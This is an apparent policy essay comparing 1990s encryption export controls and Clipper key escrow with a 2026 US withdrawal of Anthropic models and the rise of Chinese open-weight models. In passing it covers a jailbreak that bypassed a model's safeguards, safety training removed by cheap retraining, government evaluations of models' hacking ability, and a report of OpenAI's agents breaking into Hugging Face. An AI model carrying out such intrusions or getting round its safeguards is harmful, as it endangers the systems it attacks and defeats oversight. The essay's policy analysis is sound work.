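Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four measures: how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the two sides could not agree on what the Amazon report showed. Officials would still have to decide how high a score justifies withdrawing a model.

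### Enforcement compared with the 1990s

The Commerce Department stopped the use of Fable 5 within a few hours by sending one letter. Customers reached the model only through Anthropic's own service or those of a few large cloud companies, so officials had no privately held copies to pursue. Copies of PGP, by contrast, circulated abroad while the Justice Department spent three years investigating the program's author.

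They had much less success in separating foreigners from Americans. In 1994 the State Department accepted that a server could offer encryption software if it took connections only from the United States and Canada. A computer could apply that test, though it was easy to evade, but it cannot tell from an internet address whether someone in Chicago is an American citizen. Anthropic therefore had to withdraw the models from Americans too, just as Netscape had offered most of its American users weak encryption because it could not keep foreigners from downloading the strong version.

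A developer might avoid such a shutdown by checking identities in advance, as banks do. That could make a selective order workable, but the developer would have to collect proof of nationality from hundreds of millions of people. The companies that use its models would also need to know which of their employees were using them.

People had already used the models for three days, and the order could not take back any answers they had saved, perhaps to train another model through distillation. The order also left similar models on the market, so if Anthropic was right about what those other models could do, an attacker who had wanted to use the bypass lost very little.

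The order lasted less than three weeks, too short a time to show whether the government could have kept foreigners from obtaining AI this capable. The encryption rules came under pressure over several years, as foreign products improved and American companies lost sales. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, expects strict AI controls to have a similar effect. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that American controls encouraged foreign buyers of encryption, night-vision equipment and commercial satellites to look elsewhere. He also considers loose controls unsafe, because exported technology eventually reaches China and Russia.

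### Lost access and the search for alternatives

The order interrupted work by some of the people best placed to make the models safer. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating them. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the NSA, which had been using Mythos, was also affected. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses in allied countries lost access without warning or any right to compensation, some in the middle of a task.

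Allied organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence had to wait longer than their American counterparts. The organisations that regained access on 26 June were all American, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

It is less clear how much this weakened anyone's defences. A group of security professionals wrote in a letter, quoted by the IAPP (an association for privacy professionals), that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Defenders did lose access to these two models, but they could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, and none of these sources identifies an attack that succeeded because of the shutdown.

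Foreign developers quickly made use of the episode. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

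Graylin and Rosenwasser say that all three launches were responses to the order. This is only partly convincing. Large models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have built GLM-5.2 before the letter arrived, though it may have changed the release date or advertising afterward. Sakana's slogan is much better evidence of a response, because it mentions export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser also believe that the order did lasting damage to foreign trust in American AI. That is plausible, but the launches show only that sellers expected customers to care about losing access, not whether customers changed suppliers.

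According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, argues that the order was probably a response to a security problem and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He may well be right about the motive, but a hospital or ministry that loses its software has the same problem either way, and Washington's first letter made no exception for allies.

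Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington. Few countries could do the same with frontier AI, because the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year. Woodward and Rogoyski think most could realistically run models on their own computers and control their use, but could not keep up with the leaders in training new ones. For those countries, the most practical protection against another American order is to keep a copy of an open-weight model.

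## Open-weight models from China, 2025 and 2026

A government or company that wants an advanced model nobody else can switch off will probably use a Chinese one. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and Chinese companies have since published most of the strongest open-weight models. Publishing weights is the closest modern counterpart to publishing the code of an encryption program such as PGP.

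### What a release makes irreversible

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, withdraw the model or fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed. If Beijing ordered Moonshot AI to withdraw Kimi K3, the company could close its own service, but every downloaded copy would keep working.

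Once a model's weights are released, only the safeguards trained into them remain, and retraining can remove those cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a model hosted by OpenAI with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Closed models are therefore also vulnerable if customers can retrain them, but OpenAI can inspect the training examples or stop offering retraining. The publisher of an open-weight model can do neither.

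Moonshot has tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training, a safeguard that is harder to reverse. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks before publishing K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the published version solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent three months earlier, so the cut removed a small part of a large improvement. Moonshot's rival DeepSeek had already published a model that scored 85.7 per cent.

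### What a user needs to run a large model

Kimi K3 is easier to copy than to run. Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, calculates that its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, because Moonshot trained the model to use only four bits per weight. Copying that much over a one-gigabit connection takes about three hours. To answer requests at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold all the weights, along with some working data, in the fast memory of its AI chips. In practice, this takes at least eight of the newest chips, and renting eight costs about $27,800 a month.

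A hospital, a ministry or a well-organised criminal group can afford this, but it makes no sense for one person. Dugan estimates that even a heavy user would pay at most $750 a month to use K3 through a hosting company. He works for DigitalOcean, which sells both options, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Most people who use the largest open-weight models will therefore depend on somebody else's chips, and the host could keep records or refuse service. But these users can change hosts, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

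Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 estimate that models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip match frontier models within a year of their release. PGP ran on any personal computer, so users of published encryption did not have to wait that long.

### How well Kimi K3 could hack

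Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested K3 before its weights came out. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. Neither agency had the power to delay the release.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to build an attack in stages, from crashing the software to taking control of it. The most serious result, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any commands on the target.

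The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
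| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run any commands, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model at hacking. The 76.2 per cent average for American models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

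K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, well behind the two best closed models, which managed six and seven. An attacker who can keep trying may not mind the difference much. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance, 22 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. This overstates an attacker's chances against a real network, because the simulated one had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for an attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own after someone had given it access.

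The agencies called their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so K3's overall rating for hacking is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the ratings of other models. The agencies also switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the difference between what a criminal could get from K3 and from a closed model was probably smaller than the table suggests.

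### The gap in months

Officials who hope to use a delay need to know how long it lasts. AISI estimated its length by finding the closed model that each open one matched. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In the simulated network it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking. The two organisations use different tests, so it is hard to say whether the gap is still narrowing.

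The newest estimate of the general gap is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models of different ages on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counts the days since the first closed model with at least the same score became publicly available. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best closed model on that date scored 368.

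Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, using its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a gap of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. All of these estimates compare public releases. As Raschka notes, American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between what China publishes and what American companies can do is probably longer.

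Less than five months after the June 2026 order, anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score on Raschka's index than Claude Fable 5. On 1 December Amazon, whose researchers had reported the fault in Fable 5's safeguards, published the weights of its own model, Ergo, which matched Fable 5's score. These scores do not show that either model could hack as well as Fable 5, but if a licence requirement had stayed in force since June, it would by then have protected much less than when it began.

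A delay of four to seven months gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equivalent model without safeguards, but defenders have to be quick. In a test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders use open-weight models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the platform used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods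 in a week.

### Who uses Chinese models

Hugging Face's report on open AI in autumn 2026 found that Chinese models made up most of the platform's most popular open models, according to a summary in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Developers had built more than 170,000 further models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. These numbers measure developers' interest better than everyday use, because many of the 170,000 may be experiments that hardly anyone ran.

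Price is a large part of these models' appeal. According to the same report, Z.ai's list price for GLM-5.2 was $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 came out ahead in one web design test. Airbnb said it relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", a remark the House Select Committee on China quoted in a letter to the company. The coding company Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its Cursor tool, on Moonshot's Kimi, according to a news report excerpted on Slashdot. The head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase has also praised Chinese models for reducing costs.

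On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation into this trend. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere were using the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen found that this use was already widespread but hard to track, as one would expect of software that companies can run privately. They also concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance.

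In the foreword to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, the chairmen compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight models. They also propose tracking which models are running, sharing information about threats, penalising firms that copy American models, and making rules with allies.

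The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A telephone network depends on its supplier for parts and updates, but a downloaded model needs nothing more from its developer, and a company can often replace it without changing any hardware. The chairmen's better argument is that ordinary tests may not detect everything a Chinese model has learned to do. For example, a model could write insecure code only in certain circumstances. Buyers of weakened encryption products had the same problem, because the products appeared to work.

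Their main remedy, a competitive American open-weight model, would reduce dependence on China but would not restore control over the technology, because foreigners could download it as easily as a Chinese one.

### How much distillation explains

American officials say Chinese companies caught up partly through distillation, by sending American models a very large number of requests and training their own models on the answers. Answers that include reasoning are especially useful because they contain worked solutions that people would otherwise have to write or a model would have to find by trial and error. A company can collect these answers through an ordinary customer account.

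The NSA and two other agencies named six companies in their September 2026 accusation. The Next Web's September article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among them. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

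In Reuters' November 2026 report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed American official said Washington considered this practice the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House chairmen agree with the official and add that American firms also help to supply Chinese developers with training data.

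The length of the gap cannot settle the dispute, because a company that copied released models would trail them by some months, and so would an honest competitor with fewer chips. K3's July results are a little more informative. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why the model did so much worse at building exploits than American models. This makes sense if the public versions of those models refuse such requests, since a model trained on their outputs would learn little from refusals. But if that was the reason, Moonshot soon found another way to teach the skill, because three months later K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of the company's exploit tasks.

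Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement to much more computation in the later stages of training, when the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company would be unlikely to mention any copying. But by Moonshot's own figures, its model scored 65.7 per cent on one coding test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2. Copying Astra alone could hardly produce a higher score than Astra's, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than both. Distillation probably shortened the work considerably, but the Chinese companies also have their own skills and methods, which they would keep even if American developers blocked every suspicious account.

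### Legal obstacles to restricting publication

American export rules generally do not cover unclassified software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, so sending it abroad needs no licence. In the 1990s the government excluded encryption software from this exemption. The Commerce Department could try to exclude model weights too, but its short-lived rule of January 2025 did not cover published weights. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

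An exception would mainly bind American publishers. Officials could claim authority over a Chinese model trained on chips containing American technology, as the 2025 rule did, but they could do little to enforce that claim in China. They have more power over what Americans buy. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. That ban also cut off the updates the software needed, but a similar ban would not stop a downloaded model from working.

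Any restriction on American publishers would also raise the constitutional question that the encryption cases left open. Researchers publish weights partly to communicate with one another, and others study them to learn how a model reaches its answers. The appeals judges in the Bernstein and Junger cases protected source code for similar reasons. If weights had the same protection, a rule requiring publishers to get permission first would be a prior restraint. American users might also have a claim. In 1965, in a case about a Chinese magazine, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it.

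The opposing argument is that a programmer can read source code and follow the ideas in it, but nobody can read a list of 2.8 trillion weights, which mean nothing until a computer runs them. That makes weights closer to object code, which the Bernstein judges did not consider. Even if weights count as speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. Under that approach, a restriction must serve an important purpose and limit no more speech than necessary.

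A narrow rule against publishing models that testers had found able to carry out serious attacks would have a fair chance of meeting that standard, much better than a licensing requirement for all large models would have. Under either rule, the government would find it harder to justify silencing an American publisher when a Chinese company offers the public an equivalent model.

### Whether US controls push users towards China

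*The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that restricting access without providing a supervised alternative will send users to unofficial channels and to suppliers outside Western regulation. It cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, in which 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. The survey is good evidence that employees get round workplace rules, but it shows little about how countries respond to export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski make a more direct argument, that the June order gave smaller states a reason to keep open-weight models as insurance.

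Much of the growth in Chinese models came before the June order, so the order can't explain it. American companies had already adopted the models when the House committees opened their investigation in April. Those companies faced no export restriction, and most said they chose the models because of cost. The releases were also regular. Epoch AI had measured an average gap of about three months in October 2025, long before Washington blocked a model. The order may have had a greater effect on foreign governments, which care more than Airbnb does about losing access, but no figures show this.

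Chip controls appear to slow Chinese developers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. In July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, which, if true, suggests that it could not get enough chips legally. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. K2.5 still came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release.

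The shortage also gives Moonshot a reason to publish its models' weights. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can keep users it would otherwise lose by letting other companies host its model. An American congressional commission, quoted in The News, found that China's open ecosystem helps its developers stay near the frontier despite their lack of compute. Chip controls may therefore delay and somewhat weaken Chinese models while encouraging their developers to give them away.

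Chinese models have won American customers while still a few months behind US models. Customer loyalty made the encryption rules effective, and US officials can rely on much less of it with AI.

Beijing could do more than Washington to reduce the supply of open weights. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that the Chinese government is considering limiting overseas access to the country's leading models. If it stopped developers from publishing the weights, foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded but would need a new supplier to keep up with the frontier.

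## The Clipper chip and key escrow, 1993 to 1998

Export licences slowed the spread of encryption but gave officials no power over products sold within the United States. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that worried officials. It plugged in between an ordinary telephone and its handset, digitized the speaker's voice and encrypted it with DES. The National Research Council describes it as the first encrypted telephone marketed by a major corporation.

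On 16 April 1993 the White House announced an alternative, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt calls more strongly than DES while letting officials with a warrant decrypt them. John Podesta, a White House aide, said that July that the government had hired a company in late 1991 to design the chip, so AT&T's device probably hurried the project along rather than inspiring it. AT&T agreed to use Clipper instead of DES and recalled the original model, and the government promised to buy many of the new ones.

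### The case for escrow

American police may listen to a suspect's calls if a judge approves, but cheap encryption threatened to make those calls unintelligible. In *Statement of Jo Ann Harris* (1994), the Justice Department told senators that drug traffickers, organised crime groups and street gangs all relied on electronic communications. In *Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (1997), the FBI's director described a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two road tunnels in New York. He said court-approved surveillance had let agents stop the plotters while they were mixing the explosives.

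Officials said that escrow gave them no new right to wiretap. The police would still need a court order, and two other agencies would have to release the key. Users would get stronger encryption than most products offered. Without escrow, the police would have to break each kind of encryption they encountered, which Podesta thought might be unaffordable and too slow to follow a conversation in real time.

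Freeh also explained why the market would not solve the problem. Companies want spare keys to their stored files in case an employee loses the originals or holds them for ransom, but they have much less use for spare keys to telephone calls. Only the police need those, so customers would not ask for them.

He accepted that some criminals would always use something else. Podesta had said the same, but expected most people to buy whatever was easy to use and widely available. This was reasonable, since the export rules depended on the same habit.

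The NSA's director, Admiral McConnell, said in *Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Technology and the Law Subcommittee* (1994) that the programme served both surveillance and security, which he called "seemingly conflicted interests". The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) said that exported encryption could obstruct foreign intelligence work.

There was little evidence of harm. Freeh counted 12 court-approved interceptions that encryption had frustrated in 1996, up from 5 the year before. Over three years, the number of FBI computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 20 to 140. Like Inman in 1979, the FBI wanted limits before it could show much damage, because it expected that limits would come too late if it waited.

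### How the chip worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had developed for government use. Its 80-bit keys had more than 16 million times as many possible values as DES keys. The machine that broke DES in 1998 would have needed about 425,000 years to try every Skipjack key.

The government kept the Skipjack cipher secret so that nobody could build a version without escrow and foreign adversaries could not copy it. The manufacturer sealed it inside a tamper-resistant chip. To reassure the public, officials invited outside experts to examine the design. Six declined and five accepted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says She Can’t Crack the Clipper Chip*. The five reported no significant risk that a shortcut could break the cipher, and estimated that it would be 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.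 That figure follows from Skipjack's keys being 24 bits longer than those of DES, if the cost of computing halves every 18 months.

The two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key for each call and encrypted the conversation with it. Each chip also had its own permanent unit key, and all the chips shared a family key.

The manufacturer made each unit key by combining two random 80-bit numbers, using the same bit-by-bit addition as DES. With four bits, for example, 0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100. Someone who has only 0110 learns nothing about the result, because the other number could be anything. One number went to NIST and the other to the Treasury Department. Both belonged to the executive branch, although the White House had promised "two independent entities".

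Before a conversation began, each chip sent the other a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, made up of three parts:

| Part of the access field | Size |
|---|---|
| Serial number of the chip | 32 bits |
| Session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key | 80 bits |
| Checksum, a short number for detecting a false or damaged field | 16 bits |

The chip encrypted the whole field with the family key. To listen to a suspect, an official would have to:

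1. Get a court order and record the encrypted call, including the access field.
2. Decrypt the field with the family key to find the chip's serial number.
3. Give the serial number and proof of legal authority to both agencies, which would each release their part of the unit key.
4. Combine the two parts and use the unit key to decrypt the session key.
5. Decrypt the conversation with the session key.

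The unit key never changed, so an official who kept it could decrypt any other recorded call from the same telephone, past or future. Podesta said the government was designing systems to destroy the key when the legal authority expired. That limit depended on officials following the procedure, because nothing in the encryption enforced it.

### Blaze's false access fields

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know what stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a valid access field. The NSA gave him samples of Tessera, a plug-in computer card whose chip used the same escrow system, and agreed to let him publish what he found. Blaze recounts the experiments in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

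The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field with the right checksum. The checksum depended on the current session key, so a field from an earlier session did not work. Blaze also found that the chip rejected a field if he changed a single bit. But the receiver did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the checksum, not whether the serial number and encrypted session key were genuine.

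A random 128-bit string has one chance in 65,536 of passing a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random strings on their own chip until it accepted one, and then send that string to the other party. The other chip would accept it too and the conversation would go ahead, but anyone tapping the line would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key. In his 1994 paper, Blaze reported that his card took about 38 milliseconds per attempt, or 42 minutes for an average search.

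Few people would wait 42 minutes to start a telephone call, but the delay would matter much less for email. On a call, the other person's telephone also sent an access field. If that field was genuine, the police should still have been able to get the session key from it, so both callers would probably have had to forge their access fields.

Blaze had not broken Skipjack or found a way to listen to anyone else. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met the government's "basic design objective", which was true for people who used the chip as sold. Podesta had acknowledged a year earlier that a determined criminal also had an easier method, which was to encrypt a message with another product before sending it through Clipper. The police would then face a second layer of encryption that they could not remove.

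A longer checksum would have fixed much of the problem, since with 32 bits the average search on Blaze's card would have taken about five years. But the government had asked the public to trust a secret design, and an outsider with a sample card had found how to bypass its central feature. *The New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

### Why hardly anyone bought it

The public already disliked the plan. Kehl and colleagues report that only 2 of the 320 comments NIST received in 1993 were favourable, and that more than 50,000 people signed a petition against it. In a CNN/*Time* poll in March 1994, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. Public opposition alone had not stopped the government, which by then had adopted the chip as a voluntary federal standard.

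Price was another obstacle. The White House had promised "relatively inexpensive" devices, but AT&T's cost more than $1,000 each. No other company made a full product with the chip. Blaze points out that computers were becoming able to encrypt in software at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required special hardware from a single supplier. Location checks in AI chips would not face this competition, because no software can replace the chip.

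Foreign customers had even less reason than Americans to buy a telephone when two American agencies held its keys, since Americans could at least rely on their own courts to limit official access. Twenty-six large computer companies criticised the plan in 1993 as economically unsound. Their warnings about foreign buyers were mostly predictions, because Clipper never reached foreign markets in large enough numbers to test them.

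Making the chip voluntary also weakened the case for it. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that sophisticated criminals would choose the one system whose keys the government held when they could buy many others. Public knowledge of the arrangement made it easier for the intended targets to avoid, and the White House had promised not to conceal it.

Escrow technology did better where the government controlled the users. In 1995 the Defense Department specified 750,000 encryption cards containing a chip related to Clipper for its messaging system, according to the National Research Council. Military staff did not choose their own equipment, and they had little reason to object to their employer being able to read official messages.

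In the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, Congress required telephone companies to keep their digital networks open to lawful wiretaps. After pressure from privacy advocates, Congress did not require the companies to decrypt a customer's messages unless they had supplied the encryption and held the key. Officials can inspect and fine a telephone company, but customers who encrypt their messages with free software do not depend on such a company for the encryption.

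### From key escrow to key recovery

By January 1995 an analyst was calling Clipper dead in the *Wall Street Journal*. The administration then tried to persuade software companies to build escrow into their own products. Under its 1995 proposals, which opponents called "Clipper II", companies could export ciphers with keys of up to 64 bits if government-approved private firms held copies of the keys.

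Congress had meanwhile set aside $800,000 for an independent study of encryption policy by the National Research Council. The NSA told senators in 1994, in *Written Questions for VADM McConnell*, that the escrow programme could not wait for the results. The council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, found that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. It said that a ban on products without escrow would be technically easy to get round and would almost certainly raise constitutional objections over free speech.

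The council sided only partly with the industry, since it wanted the government to relax export controls gradually and keep some of them. It also concluded that the country could debate the policy reasonably using unclassified information, rejecting the idea that only people with access to secrets could judge it.

In July 1996 the White House proposed a new version of key escrow called "key recovery". Private firms would hold the keys, and customers could use them to recover their own files. That October the government temporarily allowed exports of 56-bit products, but companies had to renew their licences every six months by showing progress towards key recovery.

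This bargain won more support than Clipper had. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA Data Security, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and more than 50 eventually joined, but their commitment is doubtful. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, wrote in *The New York Times* in September 1997 that the plan was like giving the government keys to people's whole lives. He later said that some members had joined only because they did not want to refuse a government proposal.

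The promise that escrow would remain voluntary was also becoming less credible. A secret 1992 FBI report had already argued for banning encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time. In *Freeh Testimony 7/25/96*, Freeh (1996) admitted to a senator that he would seek a ban if people did not widely adopt escrow. *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow* (McCullagh, 1997) reports that in September 1997 law enforcement officials asked for access to be built into every encryption product sold in the United States, "like an airbag in a car". Congress never passed such a law.

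American officials also needed other countries to adopt similar systems. Robert Litt told a House subcommittee that month that much of the world was moving towards a consensus for key recovery (*Testimony of Robert S. Litt*, 1997). But the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had already declined to endorse key recovery that year. France supported the American proposal, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil-liberties grounds. In October the European Commission also rejected key recovery, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay off the internet.

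### What sank the policy

The White House never gave a single reason for abandoning key escrow. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 participants in the dispute, including former officials, lobbyists and critics. They conclude that the industry's fear of losing foreign sales was the decisive reason. Microsoft led much of the lobbying, often through trade associations, and argued that foreigners would not trust American products if Washington could get the keys.

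Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". His account deserves some weight because he saw the advice that went to the president. William Reinsch, then in charge of export controls, said everybody understood the policy could not work without the companies' cooperation.

Other explanations fit the interviews less well. PGP was too difficult for most people to use, and McConnell remembered it as "background noise" in policy discussions. Congress considered bills for and against escrow but passed none. McConnell said the policy papers sent to the president never mentioned the constitutional cases over encryption code.

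Richard George, a former NSA technical director, disagreed. He thought court rulings had been the main cause and industry had not been a big influence. Jarvis and Martin suggest that he may not have been in a position to see the lobbying. That may be true, but some of the witnesses who credited lobbying had reason to overstate its importance. Bidzos credited lobbyists he had enlisted himself. The interviews also took place in 2021, more than 20 years after the events.

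Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper. Jarvis and Martin reply that the escrow policy lasted another three years and that none of their interviewees thought his paper was decisive. Both accounts can be largely right, because the chip failed well before the policy did. The price, public distrust and Blaze's paper are enough to explain why Clipper had found few customers by 1995. Software key recovery did not need the expensive chip, but it depended on companies that wanted to sell abroad, and their resistance best explains why it ended. Blaze believes escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder design.

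The growth of public research on cryptography probably mattered more than the interviewees' remarks about PGP suggest. American companies' warnings that they would lose foreign customers were credible only because foreign programmers also knew how to write strong encryption. Otherwise, foreign buyers would have had to accept escrow or go without strong encryption.

Nobody tested the industry's prediction. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that each country might have kept the keys to products sold there, so that a Turkish court, for example, would have controlled access in Turkey. He may be right that some governments would have liked this. But companies in those countries would still have had to trust American software to send the keys only to their own country. And in 1997 the OECD and the European Commission showed little enthusiasm for key recovery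 of any kind.

### The security argument against built-in access

In 1997, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Hal Abelson, Blaze, Diffie and Rivest, published a general objection to key escrow. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* addressed whether anyone could build such a system safely, leaving aside whether the government deserved to hold the keys.

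Ordinary encryption has to protect the key only at the two ends of a conversation. Built-in access adds a second system for unlocking messages, which must stay secure for years, respond quickly at any hour and serve many police forces without alerting the user. Abelson and colleagues thought building this on a large scale would be "enormously complex" and beyond the field's competence at the time. Each new component, procedure and employee could introduce a weakness. The flaw Blaze found was a fairly harmless example because it let users evade police access, but a similar mistake in how an agency released keys could expose users' messages.

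The stored keys would also have been a valuable target. A spy who stole the family key and both parts of Clipper's unit keys could have decrypted every Clipper call they had recorded. Splitting the unit keys between two agencies made that theft harder, but would not have reduced the damage if it succeeded.

The same experts and four others returned to the subject in 2015 with *Keys Under Doormats*. By then many internet services used a fresh key for each session and destroyed it afterwards, so someone who later broke into a computer could not decrypt recordings of earlier sessions. A system that guarantees access gives up that protection, because it has to preserve a key or some other way to recover the message. *Keys Under Doormats* also cites a case in Greece, where intruders secretly turned on wiretapping functions in Vodafone's network in 2004 and 2005 and listened to about 100 people,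 including the prime minister.

Supporters of lawful access reply that a security risk alone doesn't justify rejecting a system, because society also has to count the crimes that police could have prevented or solved. They also point out that companies already guard keys that would be disastrous to lose, such as those that approve software updates for millions of computers. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can protect a valuable key. But a company can lock an update key away and let a few employees use it occasionally, while an access system has to answer requests from many police forces every day. The comparison is therefore most convincing for a system that handles few requests.

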